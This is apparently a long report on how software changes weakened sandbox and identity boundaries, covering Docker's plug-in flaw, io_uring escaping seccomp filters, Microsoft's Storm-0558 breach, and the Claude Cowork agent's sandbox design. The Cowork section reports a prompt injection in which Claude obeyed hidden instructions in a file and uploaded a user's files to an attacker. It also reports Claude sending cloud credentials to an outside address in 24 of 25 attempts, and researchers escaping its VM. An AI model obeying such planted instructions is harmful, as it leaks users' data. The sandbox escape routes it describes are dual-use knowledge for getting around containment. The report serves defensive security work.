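The bigger limitation is that a regression test checks for one known flaw. In March 2026 Docker fixed CVE-2026-34040, another flaw that let some requests avoid the plug-in's check. OSV's *GHSA-x744-4wpc-v9h2* (2026) describes it as the result of an incomplete fix for the 2024 flaw, rates it 8.8, and lists every version before 29.3.1 as affected. By that account, even the team that stayed on 18.09 had been exposed to this variant all along, and a test for the exact flaw of 2018 would have kept passing.

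A more useful test would check the security invariant that the daemon never acts on a request the plug-in has not fully evaluated. Engineers would have to generate many unusual requests and compare what the plug-in received with what the daemon did. This takes more work than repeating one request, and it still covers only the routes the engineers know about. A new interface such as io_uring, a faster way for programs to use the Linux kernel, would need its own tests.

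### Following a fix into every version

The most direct way to prevent a mistake like Docker's is to record, for each security fix, every version that should contain it, and to mark each version as fixed, not affected, or deliberately left unfixed. The record has to include versions still in development. In January 2019, version 19.03 was six months from release, so checking only released versions would have missed it.

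A month later, on 11 February 2019, Docker released a critical fix for a different flaw in both the 18.06 and 18.09 series, as its 18.06 notes confirm. That flaw had a CVE number, which people could search for. The plug-in fix was one line among many and had no number, which may be part of why it was easier to lose, though Docker has not said so. Docker's notes for 29.3.1 list the 2026 plug-in fix with its number and a link to the advisory.

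A public example of such a record is Debian's *CVE-2026-34040* page, which tracks the 2026 flaw across the Linux distribution's releases. Debian 13 has a security update with the fix, while Debian 11 and 12 remain vulnerable. The maintainers' recorded reason for Debian 12 is that they consider the issue minor, and operators can see this judgment even if they disagree with it. The page also shows why version numbers are a poor guide to whether a package is fixed, since Debian's fixed package is a modified 26.1.5, far below Docker's own fixed version, 29.3.1.

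Keeping a security fix in every version takes more work as the number of versions grows. Docker's 2024 advisory covers nine version lines, and a fix written for one may need rewriting for another. Qualys noted that OpenSSH's 2024 fix was hard to transfer to older versions because it was part of a major update. Automated searches can find where the original lines of code are missing, but they may overlook a rewritten fix, or count a fix as present when other changes have made it useless.

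This practice would not have caught the OpenSSH fault. The fix had been in every new version for fourteen years, so the record would have been correct until somebody edited the code. Repeating the check at every release might have helped, but a regression test or an automated rule would probably be less work.

### Testing the boundary after an upgrade

Operators can also run their own tests after upgrading, in line with NIST's call to verify controls after a change. For a plug-in, the obvious test is to send a forbidden request and confirm that the plug-in refuses it. This test would have passed on 19.03, because the plug-in still refused ordinary forbidden requests. Only an operator who had kept a test for the 2018 flaw, or who tried many unusual requests, might have noticed the problem, and the single line in the 2019 notes gave little information for writing such a test. Finding the OpenSSH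 fault would have been even harder, because an operator would have had to attempt an hours-long attack to test for a fault that everyone believed was gone.

So an operator's test is a weak defence against a hidden flaw in somebody else's software. It is much better at finding problems in the operator's own setup, such as a plug-in that no longer loads or a rule that a new configuration format ignores, which Docker's developers cannot test for. It would also have caught the firewall problem in 19.03.3 if an operator with custom rules had tried to contact a blocked address from inside a container. Testing takes perhaps a few minutes per upgrade on a spare machine, plus the time to keep the tests up to date. The test should attempt a forbidden action that would be harmless if it succeeded, such as attaching an empty directory.

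An agent's sandbox is probably safer if the plug-in is not its only barrier. Docker advised users who could not update immediately to stop using the plug-ins or to restrict access to the daemon to trusted parties. If an agent's code cannot contact the daemon at all, a flaw in the plug-in check matters far less. This is less convenient, because an agent that needs new containers must ask a separate trusted program to start them, and that program's rules need testing too.

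## io_uring: a faster Linux interface that widened what sandboxes had to cover

A kernel upgrade can let sandboxed code do new things even if every sandbox rule stays in place. Linux gained io_uring in 2019 as a faster way for programs to read files and use the network. Docker let containers use it by default for about four and a half years, during which researchers repeatedly found flaws in it that let a program take over the kernel. The problem arose because the sandbox filters hadn't kept up with a new kernel feature, not because someone had lost a fix, as Docker's developers did with the plug-in check.

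### What a system-call filter can see

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. It passes the kernel a number that identifies the service, along with a few arguments, and waits for the result. Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, checks the number and arguments before the kernel carries out the call, and allows or refuses it. Docker's default seccomp filter is an allowlist that blocks about 44 of the more than 300 system calls.

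Each system call takes a little time because the processor has to switch from the program to the kernel and back. The delay adds up for a database that reads thousands of small pieces of data a second. With io_uring, the program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program writes a batch of requests into one queue, submits them with a single call, and picks up the results from the other. The Linux news site LWN, in *Task-level io_uring restrictions* (2026), describes io_uring as, for all practical purposes, "an independent system-call API", meaning a second way to ask the kernel for services.

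A seccomp filter can check the call that submits io_uring's queue, but not the requests in it. Container developers who needed filtering therefore had to block io_uring entirely, as its maintainer, Jens Axboe, explained when submitting a remedy (Axboe (2026), in *io_uring cBPF filter support*).

The kernel still applies its ordinary permission checks to each request, so io_uring did not let a program read files it had no permission to read. But a statement in a threat model such as "the filter refuses these calls" would remain true after the upgrade while covering less of what the program could request. In 2025 the security company ARMO also reported that some monitoring tools built around ordinary system calls did not detect io_uring activity.

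### Google's bug bounty

Flaws in io_uring itself were the more urgent problem. Since 2020 Google has paid outside researchers who demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel, at first to test the security of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its service for running containers. According to Google (2023), the maximum reward rose from $50,000 in 2021 to $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August.

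By June 2023 the programme had received 42 kernel exploits and paid out $1.8 million. Over the previous year, 60% of submissions had used io_uring, and Google estimated that it had paid around $1 million for io_uring alone. Google had also built experimental defences against the most common attack techniques, and every submission that got past them used io_uring.

These figures are a good reason to restrict io_uring, but they don't show how dangerous it is compared with the rest of the kernel, because researchers look where they expect to be paid and one success with a new component attracts others. The finding about the experimental defences seems stronger, since no exploit of any other component had bypassed them, though Google did not say how many submissions that involved.

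The version of the announcement that Google engineer Tamás Koczka sent to a security mailing list (Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*) lists what the company did:

- **ChromeOS:** Google disabled io_uring while it looked for ways to sandbox it.
- **Android:** the system-call filter kept apps from reaching io_uring, and later versions would limit it to a few system processes.
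- **GKE Autopilot**, a more fully managed version of the container service: Google was considering whether to disable io_uring by default.
- **Google's production servers:** io_uring was off.

Google praised io_uring's speed and its developers' quick security fixes, but considered it "safe only for use by trusted components" for the time being.

A month later another member of the list asked why researchers had been able to attack a Pixel 7 phone through io_uring if Android's filter kept apps away from it. Koczka replied that the filter covered users' apps but not system services, and that in his personal opinion an attacker would first have to take over one of those services. An agent's sandbox can have the same gap, because a filter on the container does not cover a helper program that runs outside it and handles the agent's files.

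### How the container defaults changed

Docker's developers do review new system calls, one kernel version at a time. In August 2022, for example, Moby (2022), the open-source project behind Docker Engine, added rules for calls from Linux 5.12 to 5.16 to an existing release series. It allowed some in every container and others only in containers with administrator rights.

io_uring passed this review early. Docker's developers put its three calls on the allowlist in June 2019, weeks after Linux 5.1 introduced them. A filtering library that container tools depend on did not yet recognise the calls, as Evich (2019) noted in a Fedora bug report that October. The argument for admitting a different new call that year, made by Kivity, in *seccomp*, was that it "adds no special abilities" over one already on the list. This is a sensible test for a call that does one thing. It works less well for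 io_uring, which kept gaining abilities after Docker had approved it.

The weakness was publicly known by July 2020, when readers commenting on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020) asked whether a program could use io_uring to get around a filter. One answered that it could only if the filter allowed io_uring, and Docker's default did. Datadog, a monitoring company, later cited Google's findings and advised users to remove the three calls from Docker's allowed list themselves.

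Docker began blocking io_uring system calls by default in its 25.0 series, first released on 19 January 2024, seven months after Google's announcement. containerd, the program that Docker and many Kubernetes systems use to run containers, made the same change sometime after version 1.7.0 of March 2023, according to the bug report *io-uring syscalls blocked by default on containerd*. The report was filed by marklomas, whose network proxy had started crashing on startup.

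gVisor is in a different position because it answers system calls itself. An interface that appears in the host's kernel doesn't reach the agent until gVisor's developers write their own version of it. Upgrading the host's kernel therefore adds nothing to what the agent can ask for, although upgrading gVisor might.

Operators could easily have missed Docker's change. The release notes for 25.0.0 to 25.0.5 do not mention it, and the documentation's table of notable blocked calls still lacked io_uring more than two years later, on 20 March 2026, when dvdksn (2026), a contributor, proposed adding it. A user of version 25.0.4 whose program failed with "operation not permitted" filed *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile* as a bug and asked Docker to allow the interface again.

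Some users restored io_uring themselves. A developer at Osmocom, which writes open-source software for mobile networks, copied Docker's whole profile into the project to re-enable it (osmith, in *seccomp_profile*). The 850-line copy solves the immediate problem, but it doesn't change when Docker updates its own profile, so the project misses later restrictions unless somebody repeats the import. Datadog's advice has the same drawback, even though it is meant to make the filter stricter.

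### Speed, finer filters and the position in 2026

Demand for io_uring has kept growing. The widely used database PostgreSQL can read from disk through io_uring as of version 18, released in September 2025, though it doesn't by default. An agent that edits and tests code would probably gain little from io_uring, since it spends much of its time waiting for the language model. An evaluation of database tuning is more likely to need it, and the operator could allow it for that task alone, preferably inside a microVM so that a kernel takeover doesn't reach the host.

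io_uring has also become easier to lock down. Phoronix reported that Linux 6.6 made it simpler to switch off for a whole machine, and that Linux 6.7 let AppArmor, a system for restricting programs, control some of its features. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 and later turn io_uring off by default, while Ubuntu leaves it on, according to the security site trackr.live. A team that moves its sandboxes from one to the other may change the setting without noticing.

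The largest improvement came in 2026 with Axboe's filters, which can look at individual io_uring requests and, for example, allow one type of network connection but refuse another. A process passes its filters on to any process it starts, and filters added later can only tighten the rules. Leemhuis, who follows kernel development, confirmed that the work had been merged for Linux 7.0.

The filters solve the visibility problem better than the problem of flaws. They run after the kernel has copied a request's details into its own memory, so they don't have to read data that the program still controls. But this means some io_uring code runs even for requests the filters refuse, and a program could still reach a flaw in that code. The new restrictions have also had faults, which kernel developers fixed in March and October 2026.

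Docker still blocks io_uring by default because, according to its documentation, code could use io_uring vulnerabilities to break out of a container. Docker's release notes up to 24 November 2026 list no change. This caution is understandable because the default has to work on hosts with older kernels that lack the new filters. A lab that controls its own machines could adopt the filters sooner, but it would have to write and maintain the rules itself.

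### Denying new interfaces until someone has examined them

A kernel upgrade can add an interface that the people who wrote the sandbox policy had never heard of. If the policy lists what is forbidden, the agent can use the new interface as soon as the machine restarts, and the operator has to notice it and add a rule. A policy that lists what is allowed is clearly better for containment, because it blocks the interface until somebody adds it, and a missed review then shows up as a failed program instead of going unnoticed.

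Lix, a tool that builds software packages in a sandbox, switched from the first kind of filter to the second in July 2024. In the same set of changes, its developers blocked io_uring and made builds stop if the filter failed to install. Wohlschlager (2024), in *libstore/build*, did not think io_uring offered anything dangerous to a build at the time, but saw no guarantee that this would last. Blocking it had caused no known problems in practice.

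Allowlists can break programs that rely on new system calls. In 2021, Docker's filter caused months of failures by refusing clone3, a new call that programs use to start other processes. The fix by Gravi and Berrangé still refused the call for ordinary containers, but changed the error to indicate that the call did not exist. This prompted programs to fall back on an older call that the filter could check properly. The technique takes little effort and makes default denial much less disruptive, but it works only if the program has something to fall back on.

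Where there is no fallback, users may be tempted to switch the filter off. In May 2026, Docker blocked the kernel's encryption interface after a serious flaw was found. The block also broke some 32-bit programs, and Docker warned users in its notes not to respond by running containers without a filter. Five days later, Docker replaced part of the block with narrower AppArmor and SELinux rules (SELinux is another Linux system for restricting programs). The same release fixed a fault that had kept upgraded machines on their old AppArmor rules until they were rebooted, so an operator who checked only the version number would have wrongly believed that the new rules were active.

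Programs reach the encryption interface through the same call that opens ordinary network connections, so Docker's allowlist already permitted it. As with io_uring, the weakness was that an allowlist blocks new calls by default but does not block new abilities reached through a call it already allows.

Kernel developers can miss such additions too. In 2022 they merged a new kind of io_uring request without the checks that SELinux and similar systems need to refuse it. Axboe agreed the checks belonged in the first version, but said nobody had mentioned the omission when developers discussed the feature at a conference. Chamberlain (2022), in *lsm,io_uring*, replied that he had raised it there as a priority with the developer in charge, but that some things get put off for "eventually". Axboe also said he knew nobody who used these security systems. Schaufler (2022) answered that more than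 six billion devices did, including every Android phone.

An approval should therefore record the kernel version and what the interface could do in it. At each kernel upgrade, somebody can then check the new version against that record for new io_uring requests and new connection types, as well as new system calls. Operators who block io_uring entirely avoid part of this work, which is the best argument for blocking it in agents' sandboxes, even now that finer filters exist.

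The block is easy to test. containerd's developers have an automated test, about thirty lines of code, that fails if any of the three io_uring calls reappears on the default allowlist. Google also publishes this test with its operating system for containers. The test examines only the default list, so it doesn't cover containers that an operator starts with a modified copy of the list or with no filter. To cover those cases, the operator can try to set up io_uring from inside a running sandbox after each upgrade and confirm that the kernel blocks the attempt.

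## Microsoft, 2018 to 2023: a shared key service and a check nobody added

The weakness at Microsoft came from several changes made years apart, whereas the Docker and io_uring weaknesses each arose within one piece of software. None of Microsoft's changes would have opened the boundary alone. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the weakness to read the email of US officials who dealt with China. Investigators believe the group has ties to the Chinese government.

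The sequence of changes comes mainly from Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), which the company amended in March 2024, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

### Two kinds of account, two sets of keys

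When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a piece of data that identifies them to other services, such as email. The identity system signs each token with a secret key. The email service checks the signature with a matching public key, which Microsoft publishes. Anyone who steals the secret key can make tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

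Microsoft has two identity systems. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, handles consumer accounts. The newer one, now called Entra ID, handles business and government accounts. Each has its own keys, which should not work for the other's accounts. A thief with a consumer key could then read personal email but not a government department's. The security invariant would be that no consumer key opens a business or government mailbox.

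To enforce this, the service has to check both the token's signature and the key's scope, meaning which accounts the key may be used for. A valid signature shows that the token was signed with a known key, but not that the key may be used for that kind of account.

### The changes

| Date | Change | Reason | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Microsoft publishes consumer and business keys through one shared service | Customers wanted applications that accept both kinds of account | Each application that uses the service must check the scope of keys |
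| 2021 | Microsoft stops replacing its consumer signing keys | A major outage was linked to replacing them by hand | A key from 2016 stays valid |
| 2022 | The mail system starts using the shared service | Not made public | Business email accepts tokens signed with a consumer key |

Microsoft evidently knew in 2018 that scope mattered, because it updated its documentation to explain which keys to use for which accounts. It also offered developers a library of ready-made code that checked signatures, but it did not extend the library to check scope. The people behind the shared service had left that check to each application. When the mail system moved to the service in 2022, the mail developers assumed that the library did all the necessary checking, so they did not add a scope check.

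Keeping consumer and business keys separate may have taken less care before the change. If the mail system fetched only business keys, it would have had no consumer key to check a signature against, so a token signed with a consumer key would have failed the ordinary signature check. Neither publication describes the earlier arrangement in enough detail to confirm this.

The halt in key replacement is central to the Board's criticism but absent from Microsoft's post. The business system already replaced its keys automatically, and Microsoft intended to move the consumer system to the same technology. Until then, staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. They were due to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it remained valid until late June 2023, and staff received no alert about its age.

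A pause of a few weeks would have been reasonable after the procedure contributed to an outage, but this one lasted two years. Like the temporary exceptions that cause configuration drift, it stayed in place too long.

### What the group took, and how a customer noticed

The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

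According to the Board, the stolen key and the missing check together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short partly to avoid detection. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of how serious the gap was.

The first known access was on 15 May 2023, but the standard logs went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that access may have started earlier. The mail system had been accepting consumer-signed tokens since sometime in 2022, so the flaw lasted between about six and eighteen months.

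The State Department found the intrusion in mid-June. It paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of access to mailbox items, and its analysts had used the log to build an alert they called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert compared the applications opening mailboxes with the usual pattern, so the analysts could see that something was wrong without knowing about the key or the missing check. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

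Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens. The Commerce Department, which did not have the licence, learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached, 17 days after the group first got in. Microsoft could then turn on the detailed log, but could not give the department a full record of what had already happened.

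### The missing explanation for the stolen key

Nobody has established publicly how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a copy of the failed program's memory used for debugging. According to Microsoft, the dump mistakenly included the key, and staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network. The group later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation and said its technical investigation had concluded.

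Microsoft withdrew much of this in its March 2024 amendment. It had not found any crash dump containing the key. It still thought that, most likely, operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment and the group had then reached it through the engineer's account. The group did break into Microsoft's network in 2021, through an engineer who came from an acquired company and whose device was probably already compromised. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the stolen key.

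The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the theft happened. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

The Board also objected to how long the correction took. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the September post was inaccurate, but published the amendment only four months later, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed because customers who think a company has found the cause of a breach will also think it has fixed it. This seems right, since Microsoft could show that the stolen key no longer worked, but not that nobody could steal another one the same way.

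### Which review could have caught it

Neither publication mentions a security review of the shared service in 2018 or of the mail system's move in 2022. An impact analysis in 2018 could have found the new risk, and the updated documentation suggests that somebody did find it. But updating the documentation was a weak response, because documentation protects only the teams that read it, and the mail developers adopted the service about four years later.

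Microsoft could instead have made the library reject keys with the wrong scope by default. The shared service was created for applications that accept both kinds of account, and this default might have broken some of them until their developers changed a setting. But it would have protected teams that knew nothing about scope.

A review done only on paper could easily have missed the problem with the 2022 move. If a reviewer had asked who checked the key's scope, the mail developers would have said that the library did, and the answer would have been believable. Ordinary tests would also have passed, because genuine users could still read their email. A more useful test would have presented a business mailbox with a token signed by a consumer test key and checked that it was refused. The mail team would probably have needed the identity team's help to make that token, since the mail team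 shouldn't have access to signing keys.

For this reason, it makes sense to make one team responsible for the invariant and have it test every internal service that uses the shared keys. This is more work than leaving each team to test its own part, and it still doesn't cover software outside the company. Microsoft's partners used the same libraries, and the Board noted that outside applications with faulty checks could also have accepted the stolen key.

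Scheduled testing would have been a reasonable backstop. Testing the separation every six months, the interval the card industry sets for service providers, would probably have found the gap before May 2023, unless the mail system moved late in 2022. Monitoring for configuration drift would have missed the gap, as it would have missed the shared cache.

The Board's recommendations reduce the need to find every missing check. If a provider records each token it issues and refuses any that are not in the record, a forged token fails even when a service does not check scope. Replacing keys automatically and often shortens the useful life of a stolen key, and separate keys for each customer limit what it can open. At least one large cloud provider already used each of these measures. After an intrusion in 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system to record tokens where possible. The record of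 issued tokens does not work, however, for outside services that rely on the provider's login system.

The Board found that US government security rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. It asked NIST to update its catalogue of controls and FedRAMP to re-examine older certifications periodically.

### What Microsoft changed

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft revoked the key, blocked the group's method in the mail system, fixed the missing check and replaced its other signing keys. In November it announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security programme. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) said that both identity systems now created, stored and replaced their signing keys automatically, using hardware built to protect keys.

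The programme also moves Microsoft's own applications onto standard libraries for checking tokens. In September 2024 these libraries checked 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for those applications. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that April, put the share at 90%, and Microsoft reported more than 94% in November 2025.

That is a large improvement, but the percentage is measured over tokens, so a service that protects something important but handles few tokens barely affects it. Standard libraries also would not have been enough in 2022, because the mail developers trusted one of Microsoft's libraries too much. The libraries now include the missing check, but because many services share them, a new omission can spread as widely as a fix.

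Progress on the Board's other suggestions is harder to measure. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had divided up many types of signing key so that each key covers less. It also said that checks against stored records had "high coverage for critical tokens", but didn't give a number. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having met their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report had 28 objectives.

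The change most relevant to gaps between teams may be a new AI system, described in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026). Its agents together examine a cloud service's source code, identity settings, network and running state to find weaknesses that a review of any one of these would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so the system seems to raise few false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses it overlooks. An informative test would be to run it on a copy of the 2022 mail system without telling it about the missing check.

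Microsoft also wrote that protections last only if a company validates them continuously rather than auditing them from time to time. For this boundary, that would mean running the consumer-key test on every new version of the mail system.

### From mailboxes to sandboxes

Storm-0558 needed a stolen signing key to cross an identity boundary, and an agent in a well-built sandbox should not be able to reach such a key. No program broke out of an isolated machine. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well containers, microVMs or network rules withstand attack, and its victim numbers don't indicate how much harm a sandbox failure would do.

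But containment often includes identity checks. An agent may have a credential that lets it use a few services outside its sandbox, and those services control what it may do there. Suppose an AI lab has separate login systems for its evaluation environment and its production systems, then publishes both sets of keys through one service to simplify maintenance. The containers and network rules stay the same. If a production storage service that the sandbox can reach checks only signatures, it may now accept the agent's evaluation credential. Nobody has to steal a signing key, because the agent already holds a genuine credential.

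The lab could test for this by trying an evaluation credential on each production service the sandbox can reach, which should refuse it. Reviewing the changes one at a time might not be enough. When the lab sets up the shared key service, the storage service may not use it yet, so a review would find nothing wrong. When the storage team adopts it a year later, the lab has already approved it. OpenAI also pointed to seemingly unrelated changes after its own incident in 2026. One remedy is to write the new condition, "every service must check which environment a credential belongs to", into the threat model when the lab approves the shared service, and to check each later adopter against it.

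The State Department's detection method should transfer fairly well. An evaluation that repeats similar tasks normally contacts only a few services, so an unexpected connection stands out. A general coding agent would set off more false alarms because its tasks vary so much.

None of this helps with an old gap unless the logs outlast the sandbox. Microsoft lacked the records to determine how its key had gotten out, and the Board recommended keeping logs of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires. Many sandboxes exist for only minutes. If a lab deletes their logs along with them, it may later find a gap and be unable to tell which earlier runs used it.

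## Claude Cowork: moving parts of an agent out of its virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as sorting files and drafting reports. According to Anthropic's release notes, it started as a preview for Mac users on 12 January 2026 and became generally available on 9 April. On 25 May Anthropic explained how its engineers had built Cowork's sandbox and why they had then moved parts of the agent out of it. Companies rarely publish their reasons for such changes. Willison (2026), a programmer who often complains that sandboxes are too poorly documented to trust, called the account "a fantastic overview".

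### The first design and its guarantee

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Cowork's typical user can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on the user's judgment.

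The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, the VM could access nothing on the computer except the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stayed in the computer's password store. A misbehaving agent could still ruin the chosen folder, but it was meant to reach nothing more until the user connected other services.

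The agent's control loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the actions the model returns, also ran inside the VM. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a planted instruction or a careless click can get a command run without protection. Anthropic wrote that Cowork had no such program, and therefore no component with the authority to grant an exception. This makes a threat model much simpler, because a reviewer doesn't have to work out how someone might trick such a component into exempting a command.

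### Two moves to the host

Cowork originally depended completely on the VM. If the VM failed to start, the agent froze and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the control loop to the host (the user's own computer) and left the code that Claude writes running inside the VM. Claude can now keep answering after the VM crashes.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM. These programs give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. They were harder to audit inside the VM, and an update to the VM could break software they relied on. Some could not run there at all because they needed another program on the user's computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like other software a user installs, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

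Anthropic argues that moving the control loop had "minimal security impact" because the VM still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach, but it doesn't make that argument about the tool servers. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, warns that local servers may have excessive access to the machine.

Customers who had joined during the preview stayed on the older design for a while. The *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that Anthropic would email their administrators before the switch. Until then, companies on the older design needed a different threat model from those on the newer one, even though they used the same product.

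### What moved with the control loop

Anthropic's argument is right about code, because a script that Claude writes still runs in the VM under its restrictions. But an agent also reads files and web pages without writing any code, and Anthropic's overview lists file reads, file writes and web fetches among the operations that now run on the host. A permission system in the application is supposed to keep them within the user's folders and the company's network rules. These operations still work when the VM won't start, which is the reliability Anthropic wanted, but the VM doesn't contain them because they run outside it.

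In the first design, a mistake in the agent's file handling should have exposed only what the VM could access. After the move, the same mistake could expose anything the user can open. The permission system can now grant exceptions, even if its rules forbid them. Permission checks are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, Anthropic warns that a link inside an approved folder can point outside it, so software has to work out where a path leads before approving it.

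Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws of this general kind in Claude Code, which let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. A similar flaw in Cowork's control loop would once have let code run inside the VM, and would now let it run on the host. Anthropic concluded from its incidents that established components, such as hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) and system-call filters, had held up, while parts its own engineers had built had failed. The permission system appears to be one of the parts Anthropic built.

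The model is not a dependable second barrier either. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking task that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts.

The move is defensible because a tool that only reads and writes files is much easier to check than arbitrary code, and a user whose agent keeps freezing may switch to one with no VM at all. "Minimal" seems a fair description of the risk from hostile code, but it seems to understate the risk from a faulty file tool. Anthropic explains its reasoning but reports no tests of the new arrangement. An obvious test would be to ask the file tool for a harmless file outside the connected folder, with the VM running and with it stopped.

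### What outside researchers found

Two security companies found that the VM's boundary was weaker than the May account suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reported on a Windows service that runs on the host and passes commands into the VM. Armadin, which studied the service, found that it would lift the VM's restrictions on request and relied on the programs calling it to respect the limits.

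Armadin told Anthropic about this on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that this was not a security issue, because an attacker would already have to be running code on the computer. That is defensible, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files without Cowork's help. But something outside the VM could grant exceptions, and Anthropic knew this two months before it published its account. The claim may still hold in a narrower sense, that nothing outside the VM decided whether to contain each of the agent's commands. After the move, however, the control loop, which handles untrusted files and web pages, runs on the same side of the VM boundary as this service.

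The other finding contradicts the May account more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes a test by Accomplish AI in which a Cowork agent read and changed files all over a Mac, outside the connected folder, without asking permission. The VM had access to the Mac's whole file system, and only protections inside the VM kept the agent to its folder. A flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let the agent bypass them. Accomplish AI disclosed the problem on 23 July and estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix.

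It is unclear whether Cowork shared the whole file system from its first version or only in a later one. Either way, a reviewer could have discovered this by checking what the VM's administrator account could read. Checking only the agent's ordinary account would have made the setup look safe, which was true only if the kernel had no serious flaws.

### An approved address and everything behind it

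Cowork's allowlist has to include the address of Anthropic's programming interface (API), because the agent can't work without the model. That address also offers file storage. In the leak that changed Anthropic's view of allowlists, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy let the traffic through, as its designers intended, because the destination was on the allowlist.

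Cowork's allowlist entry was too broad from the first day. The functions behind an approved address can grow while the list stays the same, but here the upload function was at least two months older than the entry. The security company PromptArmor reported the leak in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after Cowork's launch. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) says the same weakness had come to light in Claude Code in October 2025. The Decoder instead traces it to a researcher's disclosure about Claude's chat product, but agrees that it was known before Cowork existed.

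The product had changed. Anthropic reused an execution environment with a known weakness and connected it to a folder of the user's documents. A review triggered by edits to the allowlist or new API functions would have missed this, but a launch review that started from the open reports against Anthropic's earlier products would probably have caught it. Both news reports relay PromptArmor's statement that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier report without fixing the problem.

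TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's VM in response. The May account describes the finished fix but doesn't date it, so the length of the gap is not public. A proxy inside the VM now checks traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session's own credential. The proxy has to be in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

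This fix covers one address. Pluto Security, another security company, found that the standard list on business plans also includes GitHub and two sites that distribute software packages. People use GitHub to publish files. Anthropic doesn't run GitHub, so it can't check requests sent there against a credential it issued.

The Microsoft 365 connector is a good example of adding functions without widening an old permission. It could originally only read and search. According to Anthropic's release notes, it gained tools on 7 July 2026 that send email, change calendars and edit files. Before a customer can use them, a Microsoft administrator has to consent to the larger set of permissions, and then an administrator has to turn the tools on in Claude. If the permission had been only an address on an allowlist, every agent that could read email might have been able to send it as soon as the tools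 were added.

For plain allowlist entries, a team could list the functions it meant to permit and check them against the service's documentation from time to time. This is a lot of work for services that change often. PromptArmor's log of changes to Claude's features and controls has more than 40 entries for the month to 29 May 2026. Tying requests to a credential or a narrow set of permissions takes more effort at first, but doesn't depend on somebody reading every announcement.

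The allowlist also doesn't cover web search, web fetches or MCP tools, according to Anthropic's guidance for business customers. That guidance says web fetches run on Anthropic's servers, but the architecture overview says they run on the user's device, under the company's network rules. The two pages may describe different versions, so an administrator should test this before relying on either. Changes to the allowlist take effect only in new sessions, so removing a risky address doesn't block it in a conversation that is already running.

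### Tools that change after approval

When the provider of a remote tool changes it, the user has approved only the old version. To address this, Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory and advises customers to treat all others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. A trial like this takes little effort, but it only shows what the tool did that day. Harmonic Security quotes Anthropic as saying it "doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server", so the directory review is probably lighter than an audit.

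By default, users on business plans must approve connector tools that can change data, once per task. Tools that only read data are exempt, but the connector declares which tools are read-only. If a provider gave one of these tools new abilities without changing its label, the tool would presumably remain exempt. People who approve 93% of requests are also unlikely to notice that a familiar tool has changed.

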